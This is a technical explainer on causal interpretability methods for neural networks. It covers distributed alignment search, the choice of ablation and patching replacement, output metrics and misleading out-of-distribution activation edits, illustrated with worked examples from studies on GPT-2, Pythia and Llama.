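One test of whether h₁ holds the first input uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives (1, 1), so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. They add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false", so h₁ fails the test. This is the only failure across all 16 combinations of base and source, which gives an IIA of 94 percent. But in 12 of the 16, the swap should leave the answer unchanged, so a site with no effect on the output would pass those too.

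Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂, so the network represents the first input along the direction (0.94, 0.34). If the researcher swaps only the part of the activation that lies along this direction, the base's activation changes from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network's output now matches the algorithm's for all 16 pairs. The algorithm was correct, and the single-neuron test failed because it intervened at the wrong site.

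In this network one can read the direction off the weights. In a language model one cannot, and distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by training. Let d be the length of the activation vector and k the number of dimensions that the researcher expects the variable to need. R is a matrix with d rows and k columns, and its columns have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The swap is

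h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Multiplying the difference between the source and base activations by Rᵀ gives k numbers, which measure how far the two differ along each column of R. Multiplying these numbers by R turns them back into a vector of length d, which the researcher adds to the base activation. The result has the source's values along the columns of R and the base's values in every direction at right angles to them. If k equals d, the formula replaces the whole vector, which is ordinary patching.

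Training then goes like this:

1. Choose a high-level model, one of its variables, a layer, a token position and a value of k.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the high-level model with the variable swapped and record its output as the label.
3. Start with an arbitrary R. Run the network on a base input, apply the formula at the chosen site, and let the remaining layers finish.
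4. Measure how much probability the network gives to the label, and adjust R by gradient descent to raise it. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such steps, compute the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Before DAS, researchers had to test sets of neurons one by one, and each variable needed its own neurons. DAS searches by gradient descent instead, and it lets several variables share the same neurons as long as each variable lies along a different direction.

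Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to two tasks. In the first, a small network received four items w, x, y and z and had to decide whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with an IIA of 100 percent. In the second, a language model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS again reached 100 percent, for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But further analysis showed that this subspace broke down into a part for each word, so the model had stored the two words separately and not the relation between them. The subspaces for equality did not break down like this. A perfect IIA was therefore not enough to show whether a subspace stored a relation or only the items being related.

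Step 4 also carries a risk, because training pushes R towards any subspace that makes the network produce the labels, even one that does so through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### From Alpaca to Llama

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu and colleagues extended the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns the size of the subspace during training. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two amounts, and they found that Alpaca's computation was a good match for an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. This was early evidence that the approach works on models of a practical size, though the task was simple and the researchers had written the algorithm beforehand.

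In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "what month is six months after August?", which it answers correctly 82 percent of the time for offsets of up to 12 months. Earlier work had found that language models arrange weekdays and months in a circle, so the model might find the answer by moving six places around the circle from August. Alternatively, it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

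They first used DAS to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the offset and the answer. For example, they swapped the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", and counted the swap as a success if the model answered "December". Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month and the offset with an IIA above 95 percent. Just after it, the IIA for the month dropped by about 80 points, and they could now swap the answer with an IIA of 100 percent. They saw the same pattern for weekdays, hours and plain sums, which suggests that this MLP combines the two inputs in all of these tasks.

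That result locates the computation but fits both hypotheses, since both describe a way to get from a month and a number to an answer. To separate them, Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from a question about months into a plain addition such as "a + b =". The model should answer with a month, or perhaps with 2, if the subspace holds February, and with 14 if it holds the sum. The model gave the sum in more than 60 percent of cases and never answered with a month. That figure includes answers of the sum plus 100, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified in questions where sums are always small. Copying the subspace from questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is March.

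The swap also worked in the other direction. Copying the subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". The success rate for months was close to the model's normal accuracy, and it was at least 40 percent for each of the three cyclic tasks. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, the copied subspace still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of swaps, so the model often made the mistake when converting the sum to a month.

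In the MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, do the addition for all these tasks. They fall into groups that each track the sum on a repeating cycle. For example, a cycle of length 10 determines the last digit, and a cycle of length 2 determines whether the sum is odd or even. None of the cycles has a length of 12 or 7. There is a circle of months at the word "August", but at the last token Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

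The swaps between tasks are the strongest part of this evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on one task alone, so the training could not have fitted R to turn a question about months into the number 14. The IIA figures call for a little more caution, because the researchers tried subspaces of many sizes and kept the one with the best test score. The explanation also doesn't account for many of the swaps, since the success rate was 60 percent.

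### How learned subspaces compare with other units

Methods can be compared fairly only if they are tested on the same variables and the same pairs of inputs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. One of its two tracks tests methods for locating causal variables. A method takes activation vectors from a language model, re-expresses them in any choice of units, and selects the units that should hold a given variable according to the method. The benchmark then swaps the values of those units between inputs and checks whether the language model's output changes as the high-level model predicts.

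The tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, and answering two kinds of multiple-choice question. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A mechanism for a task is worth looking for only in a model that can do the task, which rules out some combinations. For example, Llama solves 96 percent of the additions and GPT-2 small solves none. Each input comes with fixed partners for the swap, so no method can gain an advantage from easier pairs. A private test set for the sentences about names contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

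DAS performed best in this track. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than "neurons", the benchmark's term for single entries of the activation vector. This is a poor result for autoencoders, because researchers train them to find better units than those entries. The comparison somewhat favours DAS, which learns from labelled swaps of the same kind used for scoring, while autoencoders learn without labels.

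Muratore and Mathis found that DAS needs less information than researchers usually give it. Since the score depends only on the output after the swap, the researcher can leave out the algorithm and specify only the possible answers and a rule for exchanging them. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks for the colour of coconuts and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its correct option comes fourth. If the subspace holds the position of the correct option, the swap should make the model answer A, but if it holds the label, the model should answer D. Their method takes the expected answers from the model itself, so no human has to supply correct ones. On the benchmark it did about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. On science questions it matched the model's own answers,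 including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did, which helps when the aim is to explain what a model does, right or wrong.

### When the map can be any function

DAS searches only subspaces, a restriction that the definition of causal abstraction does not impose. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They allow any invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that turns an activation vector into the same number of new coordinates. To intervene, one applies φ to the base and source activations, copies some of the coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to get back to an activation vector. DAS is the special case in which φ only rotates or reflects the vector.

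Their theorem is that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so that no information about the input disappears along the way.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector would make the rest of the network give that answer.
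- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are mild. They prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but other researchers have found that this rarely happens in practice.

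The proof constructs a suitable φ. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many possible activation vectors, which leaves much freedom in how to define φ. For activations that occur on real inputs, φ can be defined so that each new coordinate alone identifies the entire activation, and any variable of any algorithm can then be read from any coordinate. A swap produces combinations of coordinates that belong to no real input, and the inverse of φ can map each of these to a vector from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such vectors exist.

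For the network that adds three numbers, the swap between [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6] at the same site would produce 14 with one map and 12 with another. Both hypotheses would get an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, so the researcher would learn nothing about the network from the experiment.

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their high-level model had a single variable for the order of the names, and their alignment map was an invertible neural network trained on a million swaps. In untrained models with random weights, the map reached an IIA of practically 100 percent. The model with 410 million parameters starts to get the task right only around training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer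 map the IIA was nearly perfect at every stage of training. A random network contains no algorithm for finding the recipient of a drink, so the map itself must have learned the task. These results also go beyond the theorem, since random networks violate its last assumption.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with the equality task and a network of three layers with 16 neurons each. With random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent. No map worked for one algorithm, in which the network first copies the item w and then computes the answer from it. Its IIA stayed near 50 percent, which is chance. When they cut the training data to 1,000 swaps, the map fitted those with more than 99 percent accuracy, so it probably had too little capacity for the full set. So in practice not every algorithm fits every network, but the obstacle may be the size of the map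 rather than a property of the network.

Wu and colleagues had already raised this worry in the Alpaca study, and Geiger and colleagues had found scores above chance in random networks with linear maps. Researchers had a similar dispute for years about probes, which can also learn a property themselves, and they never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

### Restrictions, new inputs and controls

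One reply is to test the map on inputs that differ more from its training data. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random network. On the trained network it still worked perfectly, and a linear map did fairly well. This test separated a network that can do the task from one that cannot. The result also fits the proof, in which φ resembles a lookup table that covers each swap individually and so can't handle a name it doesn't contain. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a map to work on new inputs, so researchers who rely on this test are adding a condition of their own, and they have to decide how new the inputs should be. The swaps between months and sums in Llama are a demanding version of the test because the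 whole task is new.

Another reply is to compare each score with a control. A researcher can fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to a copy of the network with random weights, or to arbitrary labels that no sensible algorithm would produce. Hewitt and Liang proposed the arbitrary-label control for probes in 2019, and Arora and colleagues applied it to causal abstraction in CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark. The evidence is the difference between the two scores. A hypothetical IIA of 95 percent would be weak evidence if the control got 93 percent, and much stronger evidence if it got 50. By this standard, the eight-layer maps in the main Pythia experiment gave no evidence, since they scored as well on the random networks as on trained ones.

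The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task, as it should if the score reflects something the model has learned. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason, and because the size of a linear edit is easy to compare with the differences that normally occur between inputs. But linear maps don't fully solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues found cases in which a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map too had learned some of the task.

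Requiring the map to be linear is justified if models encode their variables in subspaces. There is much evidence for such encodings and some against. DAS can handle the circle of weekdays by swapping the whole two-dimensional subspace, but a property encoded in a vector's length is an exception to subspace encoding.

The architecture gives some further support. Every attention head and MLP begins by multiplying the (rescaled) residual stream by a matrix, so a single part of the model can directly pick out only information along particular directions. However, an MLP then applies a non-linear function, and several layers together can use information in almost any form. As Sutter and colleagues point out, there is no reason in principle why a non-linear network should store everything linearly.

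The other justification for linear maps concerns the test itself. A linear map has less freedom, so it can do less of the computing itself and is less likely to succeed by accident. This is a good reason to trust a high score more, but it doesn't make a low score informative. In the equality task, linear maps located both equalities in the first layer and did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps found them in every layer. Either the third layer still holds the equalities in a form that no rotation can isolate, or it has already merged them into the answer and the non-linear map recomputed them. Both cases give the same IIA. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear view, but that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding, and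 elsewhere reporting how the accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex.

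## Choosing what to write in place of an activation

Suppose a researcher wants to remove the information about names from the output of one attention head in GPT-2 small. The output consists of 64 numbers, and the intervention has to replace them with 64 others. The researcher could use zeros, the head's average output, or its output on a sentence without names. Each option removes the name information but also removes or adds other things, so the measured effect depends on the choice.

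### When two actions are the same intervention

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines this problem for causal models in general. In one example, a score for heart disease equals twice the LDL cholesterol level minus the HDL cholesterol level, plus random variation. Adding a unit of LDL therefore raises the score by 2, and adding a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Both raise total cholesterol, the sum of the two, by 1, so the effect of raising total cholesterol has no definite value until someone says how to raise it. Someone who has measured only the total finds that the score rises by 0.5 on average for each extra unit, and may mistake this for the effect of raising the total.

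A defender of the original prediction could reply that neither action was a proper intervention on total cholesterol. But if only actions that produce a rise of 0.5 count as proper, no experiment can contradict the prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding rules together lead to this circle:

- An action counts as an intervention whenever its results match what the causal model predicts for that intervention.
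- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions are under discussion.
- An action does not count if it creates dependencies that the causal graph rules out.

A researcher who wants testable predictions has to give up at least one of these rules. One option is to accept only the simplest action that sets the variable, judging simplicity by a standard from outside the causal model.

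Jørgensen and colleagues regard neural networks as a partial exception. The network itself is a causal graph, so setting one neuron to 0.3 is unambiguous. Interventions on higher-level variables are still ambiguous. For example, developers could try to make a model more honest by several training methods, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention. The name information in a head's output is also a higher-level variable, so a claim about removing it is testable only if the researcher says in advance which replacement values count as removal.

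### What each replacement measures

An invented case shows how much the results can differ. A head writes a single number, 6 on the clean input and 5 on the corrupted one, and the model's output equals that number. The two inputs make up the whole dataset. On the clean input, the replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Value written | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean of the dataset | 5.5 | −0.5 |
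| Value from the corrupted input | 5 | −1 |
| Value from a randomly drawn input | 6 or 5 | 0 or −1 |
| Original value plus random noise around zero | 6 plus noise | 0 on average |
| Constant with the smallest squared error | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation measures what the model loses if the head writes nothing. Most of the −6 comes from the 5 that the head writes on both inputs, which can't help tell them apart. This constant part may still matter to later layers, but zero ablation doesn't separate its effect from that of the part that carries information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning as an activation value. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zero ablation is especially likely to produce unnatural activations.

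Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output and removes the variation around it, so it measures how much the head's response to particular inputs matters. The result depends on the dataset used to compute the average. An average over sentences like the one about Mary and John keeps the information that a name should come next, while an average over general text loses most of it. The average can also be a value the head never produces. If the seven weekdays lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which doesn't represent any day.

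Mean ablation can do a lot of harm when the mean is a value the activation never takes. Suppose a head writes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only the square of this number. The square is always 1, so the head gives those layers no information about the input. Mean ablation still changes what they compute, because it replaces the head's output with 0 and the square drops from 1 to 0.

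Resample ablation avoids this problem by replacing the head's output with its output on another input, drawn at random from the dataset. It measures how the model performs, usually averaged over many draws, when the head's output is unrelated to the current sentence. Each replacement is a value the head really produces, but it carries information about the wrong sentence, so later layers may receive "Alice" from the edited head and "Mary" from all the others.

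Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two kinds of damage in these examples. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value does by adding false or contradictory information. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they write the same constant on every input and choose the one that does the least damage:

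a* = the value a that minimises the average, over inputs x, of L(output on x with the unit set to a, normal output on x).

L measures the difference between two outputs. In practice, gradient descent adjusts the constant, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant, because a random replacement does the average damage of the values it picks, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. In the example with the square, optimal ablation would write +1 or −1 and do no damage.

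Li and Janson tested each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median unit, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. All four methods completely remove the unit's information about the input, so the extra damage under the three older methods must come from spoofing by the replacement value. For a typical unit, this was at least two thirds of the damage. The choice of method also matters for whole circuits. At 1,000 connections, the best circuits had 88 percent less error with optimal ablation than with resampling.

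Optimal ablation gives the smallest damage by definition, so the small numbers alone don't show that it is more accurate. A trained constant might even help the model in a way the original head never did. The constant must also be retrained for each unit and dataset. A comparison with patching from a matched input, in which random names replaced the original ones, gives better support. Optimal ablation ranked the units much as this patching did (a rank correlation of 0.91), while mean ablation and resampling reached about 0.83 and zero ablation 0.59.

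Patching from a matched input is narrower than the other methods because it measures only the effect of the difference between two inputs and leaves everything they share in place. In the invented case, the −1 is this difference. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that identify the answer as a country, which both prompts share. This is useful for studying how the model distinguishes the two people, but it is a serious limitation if the question is how the model determines that the answer should be a country.

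Many behaviours also have no natural matched input. The two texts should have the same number of tokens, with words in the same roles at the same positions. The *reward-lens* library pairs an answer that people preferred with one they rejected. The two can differ in length, so the library copies activations only along the length they share, which may match up words with quite different roles.

Researchers can also add Gaussian noise, which doesn't require a second text. They can add the random numbers directly to an activation, but in the better-known method, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, they add them to the starting vectors of the key tokens and then test which clean activations restore the answer. Because the noise is added to the original vector, some of the vector's information survives, and how much depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with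 slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

The replacement can also come from another model. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes running a base model and a specialised version of it on the same input and copying activations from the specialised model into the base model. If only the specialised model has a certain behaviour, this can show where in a run that behaviour takes effect.

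### The two directions of patching

Patching between a clean and a corrupted run can be done in either direction. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run and shows which sites are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run and shows which sites are enough to restore the behaviour. Despite their names, neither has to involve random noise.

Patching in the two directions can identify different parts. Suppose heads A and B each write 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. One model outputs 1 only if both heads write 1 (AND), while another outputs 1 if at least one of them does (OR).

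| Run | Output with AND | Output with OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with A's corrupted value (noising) | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A's clean value (denoising) | 0 | 1 |

With AND, noising either head alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, but denoising either alone has no effect because the other still has its corrupted value. With OR, noising either head alone has no effect because the other is enough by itself, but denoising either alone restores the output to 1. Patching both heads together changes the output in both cases and both directions, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups are far more numerous.

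Both arrangements occur in real models. A head that needs an earlier head's output behaves like AND. Backup heads, which compensate when another head fails, behave roughly like OR.

*PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes denoising with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere if copying an activation from the first run into the second leaves the answer "Rome" unchanged. This doesn't follow, because in the AND case head A holds relevant information, but restoring it has no effect as long as B is corrupted.

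Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate what successful denoising shows with an invented model in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". The corrupted input consists of random words. Noising finds the embeddings of both words, the head, and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. Restoring a late activation can therefore recover the whole behaviour even if most of the mechanism lies earlier.

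### Choosing the corrupted input

Changing different words in the sentence about Mary and John makes different parts of the model visible. The clean sentence has the names in the order Mary, John, John. This table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to it:

| Names in the corrupted input | What differs from the clean input |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | Both the right name and its position |
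| John, Mary, Mary | The right name, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Tom, Sarah | All the names, and whether one occurs twice |

The first pair is the standard one, and it can't distinguish a head that carries the name from one that carries the name's position. In the second pair, the answer is the first name in both sentences, so a head that carries only the position has the same value in both runs, and replacing one value with the other has no effect.

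Zhang and Nanda found that the heads they detected depended on which names they corrupted. When they corrupted the second mention of the giver, they detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they detected all three with almost all of their methods.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the input for a first search, because these narrow down what each part of the model responds to. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of inputs that vary everything the hypothesis mentions. The researcher then replaces the activations of all parts outside the proposed circuit and checks that the behaviour persists.

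### Measuring the change in the output

Besides the logit difference m, researchers often use the probability of the right answer or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's entire output with that of the clean run:

KL = Σ p_clean(t) × ln(p_clean(t) / p_patched(t)).

The sum covers every token t in the vocabulary. KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

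Suppose the clean run gives Mary a probability of 0.8, John 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.1. After a patch, these become 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55. Mary is still eight times as likely as John, so m has not changed. But Mary's probability has fallen by 0.4, and KL is about 0.45 if we treat the other tokens as one. The patch has probably weakened the signal that some name should come next, which cancels out in m but not in the other two measures.

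In denoising, probability can also miss heads that lower the right answer's score. Restoring one of these heads should make the answer less likely, but the answer's probability may already be close to zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with swapped names, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. One such head lowered it by 0.022, which missed their threshold for detection. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected the head. KL did too, but it can also pick up changes unrelated to the task.

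Accuracy, the share of right answers, changes only if the model's top choice changes. It can suit a final test of a circuit, but a search that uses it misses parts that each contribute a little.

To compare denoising results across sentences, researchers often normalise them:

score = (m patched − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted).

With m = +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +1.5 after the patch, the score is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means no restoration and 1 means full restoration, but scores can fall outside this range. For noising, one can divide the drop from the clean value by the same clean–corrupted difference, as *reward-lens* does. A score of 1 then means the patch lowered m to its corrupted value, and a fall from +3 to +1.5 scores 0.25.

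A patch can also score high by damaging the model's computation. A patch that wipes out the model's preference between the two names brings m from −3 to 0 and scores 0.5, although it has restored nothing. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals this. The score is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted values of m are close together, because small changes in m then produce large changes in the score. If the two values are +0.1 and −0.1, a change of 0.1 scores 0.5.

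### Tests of noise against matched inputs

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with matched inputs in 2023, when papers used the two more or less interchangeably. They ran the comparison on several tasks, always by denoising. For one test, they built 145 pairs of factual prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, answered 49 percent of the prompts correctly. They either swapped the subject or added noise to its starting vectors. The noise had three times the spread of normal starting vectors. They then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

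Noise produced a clear peak in the effects around layer 16, which fits the claim by Meng and colleagues that MLPs in the early and middle layers recall facts. Swapping subjects instead almost removed the peak, which was two to five times as high with noise across groups of different sizes. In some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave the more concentrated result, so noise does not always exaggerate how concentrated the effects are.

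The measure also affected the results. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which tokens mattered more depended on the measure.

In the sentences about Mary and John, noise apparently disrupted more than the information about the name, which may explain why it behaves differently. In clean runs, the heads that copy the right name gave it 58 percent of their attention on average. After noise on the second mention of the giver, they gave 26 percent to the right name and 21 percent to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally steer this attention, the normalised logit difference returned to 1.04 after a name swap but reached only 0.49 after noise. Part of the disagreement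 between the methods came from the measure, however. Both detected three of the four steering heads by logit difference, whereas noise had found only two by probability.

Li and Janson later revisited factual recall in GPT-2 XL and replaced the subject's starting vectors with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. The right answer's average probability was 30.6 percent in normal runs, 12.3 percent with noise and 8.7 percent with the constant. They then restored attention outputs at the last token of the prompt, again five layers at a time. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, while the most any group recovered with noise was 20.2 percent. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise.

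They had trained the constant to make restoration work as well as possible, which may partly explain why the peak was higher, but not why the values elsewhere were lower. Noise blurred the result here, but it produced the sharper peak in Zhang and Nanda's main test. The two studies restored different parts of the model and compared noise with different alternatives, but together they suggest that noise has no consistent bias that one could correct for.

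Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched inputs wherever possible and the logit difference as the measure. The models they studied had at most 6 billion parameters, but the problem with using probability as the measure is arithmetical, so it doesn't depend on a model's size. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers had largely stopped using Gaussian noise by 2024.

### Resampling to test a complete hypothesis

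The replacements described so far measure how important a part is. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses replacements to test a claim about what each part does. If the claim is that only one property of the input matters to a part, the part's activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input that shares the property.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the idea with their model of "Nobel Peace Prize". Under the hypothesis, the head passes on only the word "Nobel", and the neuron receives "Peace" directly. To test this, a researcher gives the neuron the head's signal from a run on "Nobel" followed by a random word, and the direct signal from a run on a random word followed by "Peace". Everything outside the proposed circuit gets values from random inputs. If the model still answers "Prize", the hypothesis has passed a demanding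 test, because nearly every activation comes from a different text.

One might claim that a certain head in GPT-2 small encodes only which name occurs twice. Its output on a sentence with the names Mary, John, John should then be interchangeable with its output on a sentence about a different gift with the names Alice, John, John. If the swap lowers the logit difference, the head's output also depends on something else.

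A hypothesis can pass such a test just because it allows few replacements. The hypothesis that every property of the input matters to every part of the model allows none, so the model behaves normally. A pass is therefore more informative when the hypothesis allows more replacements.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Phrase the question as a contrast if possible, such as "Why Mary and not John?", and write down before the experiment which replacement counts as removing the information.
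2. If there is a matched input with the same number of tokens, patch from it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to ablation in most situations. Use several matched inputs if the first one changes two properties at once.
3. If there is no matched input, use optimal ablation, or mean ablation if training a constant for each unit costs too much. Take the data from the same kind of text as the task. Keep zero ablation for questions about deleting a part altogether, and Gaussian noise for cases where nothing else works.
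4. Patch in both directions. If only noising finds a part, it probably works together with others, as in AND. If only denoising finds it, look for a substitute, as in OR.
5. Use the logit difference as the main measure, look at the two logits separately, and add KL to see whether the patch changes anything else. Report the clean and corrupted values along with any normalised score.
6. Repeat the most important results with a second kind of replacement. If they change, include the replacement in the claim, for example "the head matters when its output comes from a sentence with other names".
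7. Once there is a hypothesis about what each part does, test it by resampling every activation that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable.

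## Recognising an activation edit that misleads

An edit may change the model's answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts even though the hypothesis is wrong, because the edit can produce that answer through a process that never occurs on ordinary text. An edit to a part that matters can also have almost no effect on the answer. Researchers can't detect either problem from the output alone, so they need further measurements.

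### States the model never reaches on its own

Copying part of an activation from one run into another can create a combination that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The result would stay inside the region for every pair of activations only if the region were a box with sides parallel to the axes.

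Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces found by DAS. For each method, they measured how far the edited activations, as a cloud of points, would have to move to match the natural ones. In all three cases, this distance was greater than the distance between two samples of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because many such departures are harmless.

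A departure from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect the next step. When a matrix W multiplies an activation h, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. Or suppose some number is about 2 in short texts and about 5 in long ones, but later layers use only its sign. Swapping a 5 into a short text creates an unnatural state, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive. A change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter a layer in between, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

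For the harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network that takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three hidden units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. The average of the two A inputs minus the average of the two B inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a B input should make the network classify it as A.

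| Input | Units 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which is zero for every natural input. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the difference vector captures how the network recognises an A. The second edit works through a unit the network does use, but it too depends on an unnatural value. For both edited vectors, the nearest mixture of the two real A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0.

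Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to the network. Unit 3 and a context signal both count towards C. The network classifies the first edited input as A when the context signal is below 0.75 and as C when it is between 0.75 and 1, although it classifies no natural input as C in that range. An experiment run only below 0.75 would miss this. They therefore recommend reporting how far an edit moves the activations and repeating the edit in several contexts. Listing the units that become active only after the edit would also reveal unit 3 directly.

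Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training of DAS:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × (½‖h_edited − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_edited, h_target)).

Here h_target is the average natural activation on inputs whose variables already have the values the swap should produce. If a swap should turn "two months after April" into "two months after October", h_target is the average over real questions that ask for two months after October. On the price task from earlier work on Alpaca, a small ε brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the IIA.

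In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied the penalty only to the subspaces that held the variables, without the DAS loss. The distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA stayed above 99 percent. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes left out of training. So far, this benefit is limited to artificial data. The penalty also reduces both harmless and harmful departures, which Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell apart. They warn that even a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

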